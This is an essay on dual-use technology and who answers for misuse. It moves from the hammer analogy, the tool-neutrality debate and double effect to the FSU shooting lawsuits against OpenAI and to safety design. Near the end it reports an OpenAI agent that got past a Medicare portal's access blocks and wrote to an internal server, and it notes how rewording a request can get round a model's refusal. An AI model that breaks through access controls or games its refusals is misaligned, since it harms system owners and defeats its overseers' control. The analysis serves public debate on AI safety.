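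Computer security has long dealt with information that helps both attackers and defenders. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the debate over keeping such information secret back to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy got hold of it. An attacker may find a flaw even if it is kept secret. Publishing the flaw pushes the maker to repair it and teaches other designers to avoid it. Researchers usually tell the maker privately first and publish later, so that there is time to fix the flaw before attackers can read about it.

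Hall and colleagues think AI developers can learn from this experience, but it doesn't carry over to every danger, because it depends on defenders being able to make repairs quickly. A software company can send a correction to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine has to go through trials and then be given to people. Publishing a flaw in a web browser may therefore make everyone safer within a month, while publishing a way to defeat a vaccine could leave people exposed for years.

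In computer security, defenders don't benefit equally from AI. A bank with a large security team can use it to find weak passwords and change them the same afternoon. A small hospital may have nobody to run the tool, and some of its machines may be too old to update. The same model could then lower the total number of successful attacks while raising the number that hit hospitals.

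## Deciding what the maker answers for

When someone attacks a person with a hammer, the attacker is to blame. The hammer's maker may also have to answer for the attack, which means justifying its own conduct and perhaps paying for part of the harm. The maker can reply that the tool is neutral, that the maker never intended any harm, or that someone else chose to cause it.

### Pitt's argument that tools are neutral

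Chomsky's remark about the hammer illustrates the Neutrality Thesis without giving any reason to believe it. Heyndels notes that philosophers rarely give one. The clearest exception is Joseph Pitt, who agrees with the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill". Boaz Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, sets out Pitt's argument roughly as follows. (This is not the Miller who wrote about mousepox with Selgelid.)

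1. An artefact contains values, in any sense worth discussing, only if people can identify those values by examining it.
2. People cannot identify values by examining artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

One of Pitt's test cases is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. According to a famous story, the city planner Robert Moses built them low so that buses could not pass underneath, which kept Black people who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story. Pitt asks where on the plans anyone can see the racism. The plans give the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but neither measurement is a moral value. The finished bridge is made of bricks and stones, and Pitt asks what colour its values are and how much they weigh.

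The "trivial sense" in the conclusion comes from how people make decisions. Suppose engineers can cast a concrete ceiling by a proven method or a cheaper new one. How sure they need to be that the new method is safe depends on how much they care about safety and money, so the ceiling reflects their values. Pitt accepts this but points out that the result of any human decision reflects values in the same way.

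### Two ways of answering Pitt

Miller rejects both premises, arguing against the first that a value can be present even if a person can't detect it. An archer can be excellent even if a blind admirer of archery can't recognise it. Values in technology may even be most effective when nobody notices them. A law banning Black people from the beach would have met opposition, but a low bridge that serves the same purpose looks like any other bridge.

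Miller disputes the second premise and argues that people can often identify the values. Some design documents state them, and in other cases an investigator can ask why an artefact has a certain feature. Miller's test is that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and has no other reasonable justification for those features. One of Miller's examples is city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. The test isn't always easy to apply, since a city could say that the bars help elderly people to stand up.

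Miller also denies that the values are trivial, because artefacts last. If the story about Moses is true, his bridges kept stopping buses long after most Americans had turned against segregation.

Heyndels agrees that Pitt is wrong but thinks most of Miller's objections fail. The blind admirer might recognise a good archer by touching the archer's arm as it draws the bow, or by listening to the archer talk. A value also only has to be identifiable by someone with the right skills. A programmer, for example, can tell from a social network's code whether it promotes its owner's posts, even though most people can't. So values that usually go unnoticed are not counterexamples to the first premise.

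Heyndels attacks the second premise differently. Pitt treats a bridge as only a physical object, and a list of its physical properties will not include any values. But that list also leaves out what makes the object a bridge. Similarly, a complete physical description of a hammer would include its mass and shape, but nobody could tell from it whether the hammer was good or broken without knowing what hammers are for. Artefacts have functions, and researchers can discover these by ordinary methods, such as reading a designer's letters or studying what an object does in a community. Heyndels argues that when an artefact's function is morally good or bad, so is the artefact. On this view, sea dikes are good because their function is to keep people safe, and spikes on a bench are bad because their function is to keep homeless people off it.

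A tool can acquire functions its designer did not intend. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but people have used it that way. Heyndels counts killing among dynamite's functions to the extent that this use helps explain why dynamite still exists.

An artefact can also have a harmful function that nobody intended. In 2009 users showed that a Hewlett-Packard camera followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Even if its designers did not want this, on Heyndels's account the camera works against fairness, because it contributes to a wider pattern of inequality, and researchers can measure that contribution.

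This argument has a gap, because a historian can prove from archives that the spikes are there to keep homeless people away, but not that keeping them away is wrong. Pitt could also say that the historian has found the designer's values, not the bench's. Heyndels partly concedes this by tracing an artefact's values back to what people intended or culpably overlooked, and holding that only people can be responsible for them. The two sides then disagree less about who is to blame than about whether to call the bench itself cruel.

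Miller thinks it matters whether technology is described as neutral, because engineers act on the description. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that he had exploited technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks, which he attributed to the apparent neutrality of technology. Pitt has the opposite worry, that people will blame machines for their own actions. Both abuses are possible, so neither shows which view is true.

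### A neutral hammer and a careless maker

Critics of the Neutrality Thesis can agree with Chomsky that a hammer is neutral. As Heyndels states it, the thesis is that artefacts *cannot* carry moral values, so a single exception refutes it, however many tools are neutral. A hammer passes Miller's test for innocence because driving nails is reason enough for its hard face. It also passes Heyndels's test, because shops would sell just as many hammers if nobody had ever attacked anyone with one.

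A maker can be careless even when the tool is neutral. A hammer is a neutral tool, but the maker in Dunham's case still had to compensate him for the injury to his eye. A bag of cement is neutral too, but a builder who balances one on the edge of a scaffold is negligent. The duty of care applies to what people do with an object, including designing, advertising and selling it.

Pitt's own view supports this. If machines are never to blame and people are, then the people who make machines can be to blame too. Even if the slogan about guns is right that the gun isn't to blame, the person who fires it need not take all the blame. Heyndels adds that a designer's ignorance can itself be blameworthy, particularly when a technology is new and many people will use it.

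### Foreseeing harm without intending it

A maker may regret the harm it knows some buyers will do. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, is the best-known account of when it matters morally that someone foresaw a harm but did not intend it. Aquinas held that private citizens may never kill intentionally, so he had to explain why they may kill an attacker in self-defence. He answered that the defender intends to save a life and only foresees the attacker's death.

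Suzanne Uniacke, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's book, gives the modern doctrine four conditions. An act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if:

- the act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent;
- the person does not intend the bad effect;
- the good effect comes directly from the act and not from the bad effect;
- the good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

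In Uniacke's example, a driver's brakes fail on a hill. The driver swerves to avoid oncoming traffic and children on a crossing, knowing that the car will probably hit a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. The doctrine permits this, but would not permit swerving into a pedestrian to save a dog. One test of what the driver intends is whether the plan would still succeed if the pedestrian escaped. It would, so hitting the pedestrian was not part of the plan.

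A hammer maker passes the same check, because its business would do well even if every buyer were peaceful. A company that advertised hidden tracking devices to jealous husbands would lose sales if its customers stopped stalking their wives, so it could hardly call the stalking a side effect.

People who judge acts only by their outcomes, for example by adding up expected gains and losses, reject the distinction. They would keep something like the fourth condition and drop the rest. The doctrine's defenders reply that this would allow a person to use somebody as a human shield whenever that saved more lives.

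The doctrine can justify the act of a maker who foresees misuse without intending it, but only if the maker meets all four conditions. A justification differs from an excuse, which, strictly speaking, admits that an act was wrong but says that the person wasn't to blame for it. According to Uniacke, people who meet the conditions remain responsible for the bad effect in that they must take it seriously beforehand, account for it afterwards and avoid it if they can get the good effect without it. The driver who swerves, for example, must at least sound the horn. A maker who says "We never intended this" addresses only the second condition, and must still show that the good was worth the harm and that it took what precautions it could.

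### When somebody else chooses to do it

The encyclopedia entry *Double Effect and Dual Use* presents the two ideas in its title as parallel. Uniacke thinks dual-use cases are not typical cases of double effect, because the harm is usually uncertain, indirect and dependent on another person's choice. Unlike the driver's car, which hits the pedestrian directly, a hammer hurts nobody until another person decides to swing it.

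Many people feel, with good reason, that a maker isn't responsible for harm that a user freely and maliciously chooses to cause. Treating adults as responsible for their own acts means not blaming everyone who ever supplied them with anything. Without some limit like this, a farmer who grew an attacker's food would be responsible for the attack.

Uniacke compares two cases that suggest where the limit lies. In one, the Gestapo threatens to torture a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. A person who refuses can foresee the torture but gives the torturers nothing they need for it. In the other, someone takes a job as a bartender and supplies the drinks, knowing that sooner or later a customer will probably drive home drunk and may kill somebody.

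Uniacke proposes that a person is answerable for someone else's act if, at the time, the person can reasonably foresee the act and provides the means or opportunity for it. That person has a stronger duty than a passer-by to try to prevent the harm. Uniacke does not claim that people are answerable only in these circumstances.

Even a hammer maker meets both conditions, since it can foresee that attackers will get a few of its hammers, and it provides the means. But a maker can be answerable in Uniacke's sense without being guilty. It has to justify its conduct, and the hammer maker has a good justification, because hammers are very useful and it can do almost nothing to stop an attack without ruining the hammers.

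A bartender's duty grows with what the bartender knows. On the first day of the job, the bartender foresees only that some customer will someday drive drunk, which calls for general precautions such as learning when to stop serving. If the bartender later watches a customer finish a sixth whisky and pick up a set of car keys, general precautions are no longer enough, and pouring a seventh would be hard to justify. Makers of hammers nearly always know only that some buyer will someday misuse a hammer, not which buyer or when.

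It also matters how free the other person's choice was. Pitt says machines don't make anyone do anything, but Miller replies that they can steer people, and quotes Geoffrey Canada. As a teenager in the South Bronx, Canada carried a gun, which made him feel like a superhero and sure he would pull the trigger sooner or later. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. So a gun does not affect everyone alike. But if a tool does encourage the act, its maker can't claim that the act came entirely from the user.

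None of this reduces the attacker's guilt, because two people who each do something seriously wrong can both be fully to blame for the same death.

### The gun makers' defence

In 2025 the US Supreme Court considered Mexico's lawsuit against seven American gun manufacturers. Mexico alleged that the companies knew criminals were getting their guns, and that careless distribution and marketing had helped traffickers supply Mexican drug cartels. A federal law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, shields gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with guns. To avoid that shield, Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers who sold guns unlawfully.

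All nine justices rejected the argument on 5 June, as SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* records. A summary by Oyez, a website about the Court, gives the main reasoning. To aid and abet a crime, a company must do something specific with the intention of helping it. Knowing about the crime or failing to prevent it is not enough. The manufacturers did not sell directly to the dealers, and Mexico had not identified particular dealers or sales. The complaint described indifference at most. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to keep within the law, a line quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025).

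Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed and argued that Mexico was attacking industry-wide practices that legislatures and voters had chosen not to forbid (Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*).

The ruling doesn't protect all sellers from answering for buyers' crimes. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* explains that even gun makers can still lose a case. The law that protected them is about firearms, so other companies can't rely on it. The Court was also deciding whether the manufacturers were accomplices, which requires an intention to help, and a company can be careless without that intention. In Uniacke's terms, the Court distinguished foreseeing a crime from joining in it, but did not decide what a seller who foresees one ought to do.

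### The shooting at Florida State University

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several more. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student there. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*.

Prosecutors gave reporters more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, going back to March 2024. Florida Phoenix's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) reports that Ikner asked about weapons, how Florida treats school shooters, and when the student union, where the shooting took place, was busiest. On the morning of the attack, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university.

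The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead, sued OpenAI in May 2026 for gross negligence, selling a defective product and failing to warn, among other things. Gold (2026), in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*, reports the family's claim that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged" the gunman's delusions and helped with planning. WUSF's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role* (2026) quotes their central argument that the conversations together "would have led any thinking human" to see an attack coming. The family has also sued Ikner, the gunman, so they are asking the court to hold both him and the company responsible.

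OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is responsible, saying it gave factual answers that anyone could have found on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn. A month later the company was seeking to have three suits dismissed. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) describes its further argument that ChatGPT isn't a product, which would defeat any claim that it is a defective one.

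"Could not have known" may mean only that nobody at OpenAI had read the messages. That is consistent with the company's statement that it identified the account after learning of the shooting. But people can also fail to know something because they didn't look, like a bartender who never checks whether customers are drunk. The harder question is whether a reasonable company would have had a system to detect such messages.

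The answer is less obvious than the complaint suggests. The log grew by about 1,000 messages a month, counting ChatGPT's replies, and reporters picked out the alarming ones when they already knew the outcome. A criminology student might ask how the public reacts to shootings, and anybody might ask when a building is busy. But the family's argument rests on the whole series of messages, which a program can read much faster than a person can.

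OpenAI's point that the facts were public is also weaker than it looks. The fact that Ikner could have found them elsewhere affects how much difference ChatGPT made, but not what his questions revealed. A librarian who tells a stranger when the student union is busy does nothing wrong, but the case would be different if the stranger had also asked how many victims it takes to make the news, as Ikner allegedly asked ChatGPT.

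The gun makers' victory helps OpenAI against any suggestion that it was an accomplice, because nobody claims that the company wanted a shooting. It helps less against the families' claim of negligence, which doesn't require that intention. The families can also identify a particular customer and quote what he typed, whereas Mexico could not identify particular sales.

By late November, no judge or jury had decided whether the allegations were true. The families amended their complaints, and one widow argued that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November, in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, that the company had asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too.

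A Canadian case will make it harder for makers to argue that they could not have known. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Gold reports that OpenAI's staff had already flagged the shooter's account but that the company did not alert the authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, and seven families have sued. Like the bartender who has seen the car keys, OpenAI's staff had some warning, although a flag may mean anything from a vague worry to a clear threat.

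### How far the hammer comparison holds

In its reply to the Chabba family, OpenAI called ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool" that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes. A hammer maker could say nearly the same about hammers. Per Axbom, a Swedish writer on digital ethics, objects to such comparisons by imagining a hammer with the faults of an AI system. This is a fair criticism of AI systems, but it doesn't show who should answer for misuse, because hammers can have faults too and a faultless chatbot could still help an attacker. The more important difference is what makers can do about misuse after people have the tool.

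| | Hammer | AI system that runs on its maker's computers | Model that users download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the maker see how people use it? | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Can the tool decline a request? | No | Yes | Yes, but users may be able to remove this |
| Can the maker change copies already in use? | No | Yes, all at once | No |
| Can it act without a person directing each step? | No | Yes, if it is an agent | Yes, if users run it as an agent |

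Vaughan & Bushnell never learned what Robert Chappuis's workmates had done to the hammer that injured him. OpenAI had a record of what Ikner typed. The company now says that when its systems flag an account, a human reviewer considers whether to notify the authorities. No staff could read everything that more than a billion people write, so a record may go unread. But a hammer maker has no records of how its hammers are used, and a company that can search such records can't claim the same ignorance.

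A hammer maker has to decide whether to sell before the buyer does anything with the hammer, but a chatbot can decide whether to help each time the user sends a message. Its maker is therefore more like a bartender, who serves each drink in person, than a distillery that shipped the whisky months ago. The comparison is imperfect because a bartender can see that a customer is drunk, while a chatbot has only the user's words, which may be lies. Refusing also achieves little if the user can easily find the same facts with a search.

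Vaughan & Bushnell could have printed a better warning on new hammers, but millions of old ones would have stayed in people's toolboxes. The maker of a hosted system can change every copy overnight, so Miller's argument about bridges applies in reverse. Moses's bridges kept their effect because rebuilding them was so expensive, and a designer who regretted them could do little. A company that learns of a dangerous flaw in its chatbot and leaves it there for a year has, in effect, repeatedly chosen to keep it. Miller does warn that old software can be nearly as hard to replace as concrete. In 2016, computers from the 1970s with eight-inch floppy disks still helped to run the US nuclear arsenal. A hosted tool can also get worse overnight, so a claim that it is safe may be false a day later.

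These three differences give the maker more control, and so more to answer for. They apply much less to a model that people download and run themselves, so its maker has to take most measures against misuse before releasing it.

### An agent and a government website

The last row of the table is different because an agent can do harm even when nobody has misused it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

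According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI's own researchers asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test of its abilities. The portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some of the information. The agent got round the restrictions, reached the computers behind the portal and wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it opened both public and non-public files. The government said the agent had not reached any individual's medical data.

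OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while looking into other misbehaviour by its models. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

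The researchers did not misuse the agent, because it was made for looking things up. Nobody tricked it or gave it a criminal goal. If anything was misused, it was the portal, and only the agent was using the portal. But an agent can't stand trial, pay damages or feel ashamed, so calling it the culprit would leave nobody to answer for the break-in.

The case can be described as a product failure, like that of Dunham's hammer, which hurt someone while doing the work it was sold to do. The comparison fits the researchers' innocence, but it makes the agent sound as passive as a chip of steel knocked loose by a blow, when the agent met a barrier and found a way past it. A better comparison may be an employee who is told to get some figures and picks a lock to reach them. The employer didn't order the burglary, but we would still expect the employer to repair the damage and explain how it happened.

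This comparison fails because the employee could also go to prison. A human burglar is another free adult who can share the blame, but here there was only OpenAI, which had built the agent, chosen its task and let it loose on the internet. OpenAI therefore can't give the third of the maker's usual replies, that somebody else chose to do it. The second reply, that OpenAI did not intend the break-in, seems to be true. As with the driver who swerves, that leaves open whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. An agent trained to finish difficult tasks may well try to get around a refusal as it would any other obstacle, and a developer testing the limits of the agent's abilities has particular reason to expect surprises.

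The government's weak defences do little to change this. A householder who leaves a window open has been careless, but the burglar is still responsible for the burglary.

The case would have been harder if an ordinary customer had set the same task. A health economist who asks for spending figures has no reason to expect the agent to break into a portal and no way to prevent it. The company that built the agent would know far more about how it behaves when a website denies it access, even though in everyday speech we might say that the economist's agent hacked the portal. The more work an agent does by itself, the less its user answers for, unless the user asked for the harm or ignored clear signs of it.

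### The cost of giving makers more control

Holding makers responsible for any misuse they could have seen gives them a reason to monitor everything users do. People who like the comparison with hammers often like that nobody watches how a hammer is used. A carpenter doesn't have to tell the hammer's manufacturer what the shed is for. Someone writing to a chatbot about an affair, an illness or a violent fantasy may want the same privacy, and may stop writing if a stranger could read the conversation and call the police.

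The numbers make this objection stronger. Suppose again that one user in ten million is a capable attacker, so that a service with 1.2 billion users has 120 of them. Suppose also that a program flags 99% of attackers and only one innocent user in a thousand. (These rates are invented, and very generous to the program.) It would flag about 119 attackers, along with

1,200,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,200,000 innocent people,

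or about 10,000 for every attacker. Human reviewers would have to read the private conversations of more than a million people who had done nothing wrong, and even a tiny rate of mistakes by the reviewers would send police to innocent people's doors.

Makers can also restrict people without watching them. A company that fears lawsuits will make its chatbot refuse anything that sounds dangerous, and the novelist, the nurse and the criminology student will lose more than the attacker, who can try another model. A rule that punishes companies for what they know might even encourage some to keep no records, so they could truthfully say they knew nothing.

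These drawbacks are serious, but some of a maker's options involve them more than others. A chatbot can refuse to help with an attack based on what the user has just typed, without any person reading it. That takes away some of the user's freedom but little privacy. Passing the conversation to a reviewer intrudes more, and passing it to the police intrudes more still, so a company should need better evidence for each. A service that already stores people's conversations can't avoid surveillance altogether, but the company can still decide who may search them and for what.

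Jackson's point about gun makers also applies here. Voters may reasonably disagree about how much privacy people should give up to prevent rare attacks, and a jury that has just heard from a grieving family is not in the best position to decide that for everyone. A legislature could set a threshold for reporting threats, and companies would then be responsible for meeting it.

The objection doesn't apply to the Medicare case, because OpenAI was the only user. Monitoring an agent during an internal test doesn't invade customers' privacy or restrict their freedom, yet OpenAI took 54 days to find out what its agent had done.

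## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

OpenAI could have prevented the Medicare break-in by training the agent to stop when a website denied it access, cutting the test off from the internet, telling the researchers to watch more closely, or letting fewer people start such tests. Cutting the connection would have been the surest safeguard, but it would have made the test impossible, because the agent's task was to look things up online.

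Safety engineers can remove a machine's hazard, guard people against it, warn them about it or restrict who may have the machine, and they generally prefer these options in that order. They prefer removing the hazard because it doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. A guard works only until someone takes it off, and a warning helps only if people read it and care. Restrictions also keep the machine from honest people, and they fail when someone who is allowed to have it passes it to someone who isn't.

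### Four principles of safe design

Hansson lists four principles that engineers use in many fields:

- Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of enclosing it. Fireproof materials, for example, are better than flammable ones in a room that somebody has to keep cool.
- A safety factor is a reserve of strength. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the largest load it will meet in practice.
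- Negative feedback shuts a machine down when something goes wrong. A dead man's handle stops the train if the driver falls asleep.
- Multiple independent barriers back one another up. Sweden's design for storing nuclear waste puts it in a copper canister, packs clay around the canister and buries both in deep rock. If the canister fails for a reason nobody thought of, the clay may still hold the waste.

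Barriers multiply protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three barriers fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of the time, or once in a thousand. If one cause defeats all three, they fail together once in ten, and the engineer might as well have built only one.

### Safeguards for a hammer

How well each option suits a hammer depends on the harm:

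| Option | Against flying chips | Against attacks on people |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Use tougher steel | Fit a rubber head, which won't drive nails |
| Guard against it | Wear safety glasses | Nothing that would still let the head hit a nail |
| Warn | "Discard this hammer if it becomes chipped" | Useless, since the attacker means to do harm |
| Restrict who may have it | Sell only to trained tradespeople | Check every buyer |

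The first three options for protecting people from flying chips are cheap and leave the hammer as useful as before. Removing the features that make a hammer dangerous in an attack would also make it useless as a tool, and checking every buyer would keep many people from doing ordinary jobs such as hanging a picture.

Designers can sometimes find a safeguard that blocks misuse without affecting proper use, such as the stiff mechanism on a cigarette lighter. A painkiller that nobody could crush looked like another such safeguard.

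### The pill that was hard to crush

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. Its maker, Purdue Pharma, designed each pill to release a large dose over 12 hours. People who crushed the pill got the whole dose at once, but the original label said that the slow release was believed to make abuse less likely.

In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin pill and sold only a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed their pills whole got the same relief as before. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, according to a national survey.

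Over the same four years, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) investigated whether the new pill caused the increase. Every state got the pill at the same time, so they could not compare states with and without it. Instead, they compared states by the share of people who had misused OxyContin beforehand, which ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill led people to use heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common.

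That is what they found. Before 2010, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse had almost nothing to do with its rate of heroin deaths. Afterwards the two moved together, and each extra percentage point of earlier misuse meant about 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. For Rhode Island compared with Illinois, that comes to

(1.15 − 0.26) × 2.2 ≈ 2.0

extra deaths per 100,000, or twice the national heroin death rate in 2010. With more controls, the estimate of 2.2 rose as high as 3.6.

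Alpert and colleagues calculate that the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths up to 2013. I trust this figure less than the comparison between states. The comparison shows that some states suffered more than others, but calculating a national total also requires assuming that the pill would have had no effect in a state with no earlier misuse.

The economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power reached a similar conclusion from the timing. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they report estimating from the data when the trend in heroin deaths changed. The estimate was the month after the new pill replaced the old one. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks began to decline in that quarter, so a general crackdown on opioids is an unlikely explanation.

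### Where did the users go?

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) disputes this account, using records of every pain pill sold in the United States from 2006 to 2014. In these records, OxyContin made up only 3% of oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or closer to 20% after adjusting for its higher doses. Most of the rest were generic pills, which people could still crush.

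Zhang and Guth argue that people who had misused OxyContin mostly switched to those generic pills. They estimate that generic oxycodone replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in cities with high OxyContin misuse. Heroin deaths later rose in places with heavy past exposure to generic oxycodone, while exposure to OxyContin did not predict the rise. When Zhang and Guth left generic pills out of their calculations, they reproduced the earlier studies' result. They conclude that the new pill had no overall effect on heroin or opioid deaths.

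This is a serious challenge, because the sales figures in the earlier studies did not separate the two kinds of oxycodone. Alpert and colleagues checked whether misuse of painkillers in general explained the heroin deaths and found that only OxyContin misuse did, but the general category includes many drugs besides generic oxycodone. Zhang and Guth's measure of exposure also has a weakness, because it combines local sales with statewide surveys of misuse. I don't think the evidence settles which drug most users turned to first.

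More importantly, the studies agree that the new pill did not reduce total deaths. Alpert and colleagues found no net effect on overdose deaths, and Evans and his co-authors found that heroin deaths replaced opioid deaths one for one. The result looks worse over a longer period. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states up to 2017 and found that total overdose deaths grew more where OxyContin misuse had been common. Their explanation, according to NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020), is that the new pill helped illegal drug markets expand, and that those markets later sold fentanyl and cocaine as well.

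### Counting all the harm

A safeguard has to be judged by the total harm that remains, including harm from whatever people use instead. Purdue, for example, could have called the new pill a success if it had counted only harm from OxyContin.

Suppose a safeguard stops 100 people from misusing a drug, and some of them switch to another drug that is five times as deadly. If 20 switch, they are in as much danger as all 100 were before, and the safeguard has achieved nothing. In general, if s is the share of people who switch and k is how many times as harmful the substitute is, total harm falls only if

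s × k < 1.

This is why a small amount of switching to heroin could cancel a large fall in OxyContin misuse.

Safeguards don't always move harm elsewhere. Child-resistant lighters seem to have prevented thousands of fires a year, because a three-year-old who can't work a lighter usually gives up. People with an addiction have a strong reason to look for a substitute, and in 2010 they could easily find one. Someone who wants to use an AI system for an attack is also likely to look for an alternative if a safeguard stops them.

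Openly released AI models with their safeguards removed are also a close equivalent of the generic pills. If a company trains its chatbot to refuse a dangerous request, the user may be able to take the request to one of these models instead. The refusal can still help, since the other model may be weaker and some users won't bother to switch. But a fall in dangerous answers from one chatbot is no better evidence that overall misuse has fallen than the fall in OxyContin misuse was.

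### Can a model be safe by itself?

AI companies have put much of their safety effort into making models refuse dangerous requests. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that this approach is limited because a model lacks access to the context that makes a use harmful.

Their best example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link. The email might say that a project deadline is near and ask the reader to click for details, as thousands of honest emails do. It is malicious because of the page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

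They make the same argument about disinformation. Even if a model never wrote anything false, a propagandist could have it summarise a true news story and then add misleading context. They therefore think that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous sites, which have been improving for two decades.

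Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone has consented. A developer can still have the model refuse all nude images, because most customers would hardly miss them, but nobody could sell an assistant that refused to write any emails. So whether a safeguard belongs in the model depends partly on how many good uses it would block.

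Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, so blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is worthwhile, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree mainly about how often such training works.

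I think O'Keefe's side has become stronger since 2024, because models now do more of the work themselves. An agent that researches the victim, writes the email, builds the fake page and collects the passwords has information about every step of the crime, whereas a model that only writes the email does not. The phishing argument still applies to attackers who divide the work so that no single model has enough of this information, but dividing the work takes more effort and skill.

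### Upstream and downstream

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "upstream safety" for work on what a general model can do in any setting, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Downstream safety concerns a particular product in the place where people use it, which is what traditional safety engineers study.

Their example is a humanoid robot, whose safeguards depend on where it is used and so can't be chosen by studying it in a laboratory. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so its makers have to limit how hard it can push. In a factory the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need to be able to stop the robot acting by itself before they go near it.

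The hardness tests in Dunham's case were upstream in this sense, and his eye injury was downstream. Makers need both kinds of knowledge. McDermid and colleagues want downstream engineers to learn from upstream tests how a model tends to fail, so that they can work out what such a failure would do in a hospital or on a ship.

They point out that the two fields' standards are far apart. Traditional safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, while tests of AI models have reported that attempts to bypass their safeguards succeed tens of percent of the time. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the model is connected to.

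They also worry that barriers may fail together. Some developers propose using one AI system to check another. If both learned from the same data, a trick that fools one may well fool the other, so the second system adds much less protection than it seems to.

### Refusing

When a question could come from either a researcher or an attacker, the simplest safeguard is to refuse to answer. A developer who trains a model to do this has to decide which questions it should refuse, and may make it refuse too many or too few.

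Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that a model can react to a request's wording rather than to the danger of the information requested. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began with "Tell me how to".

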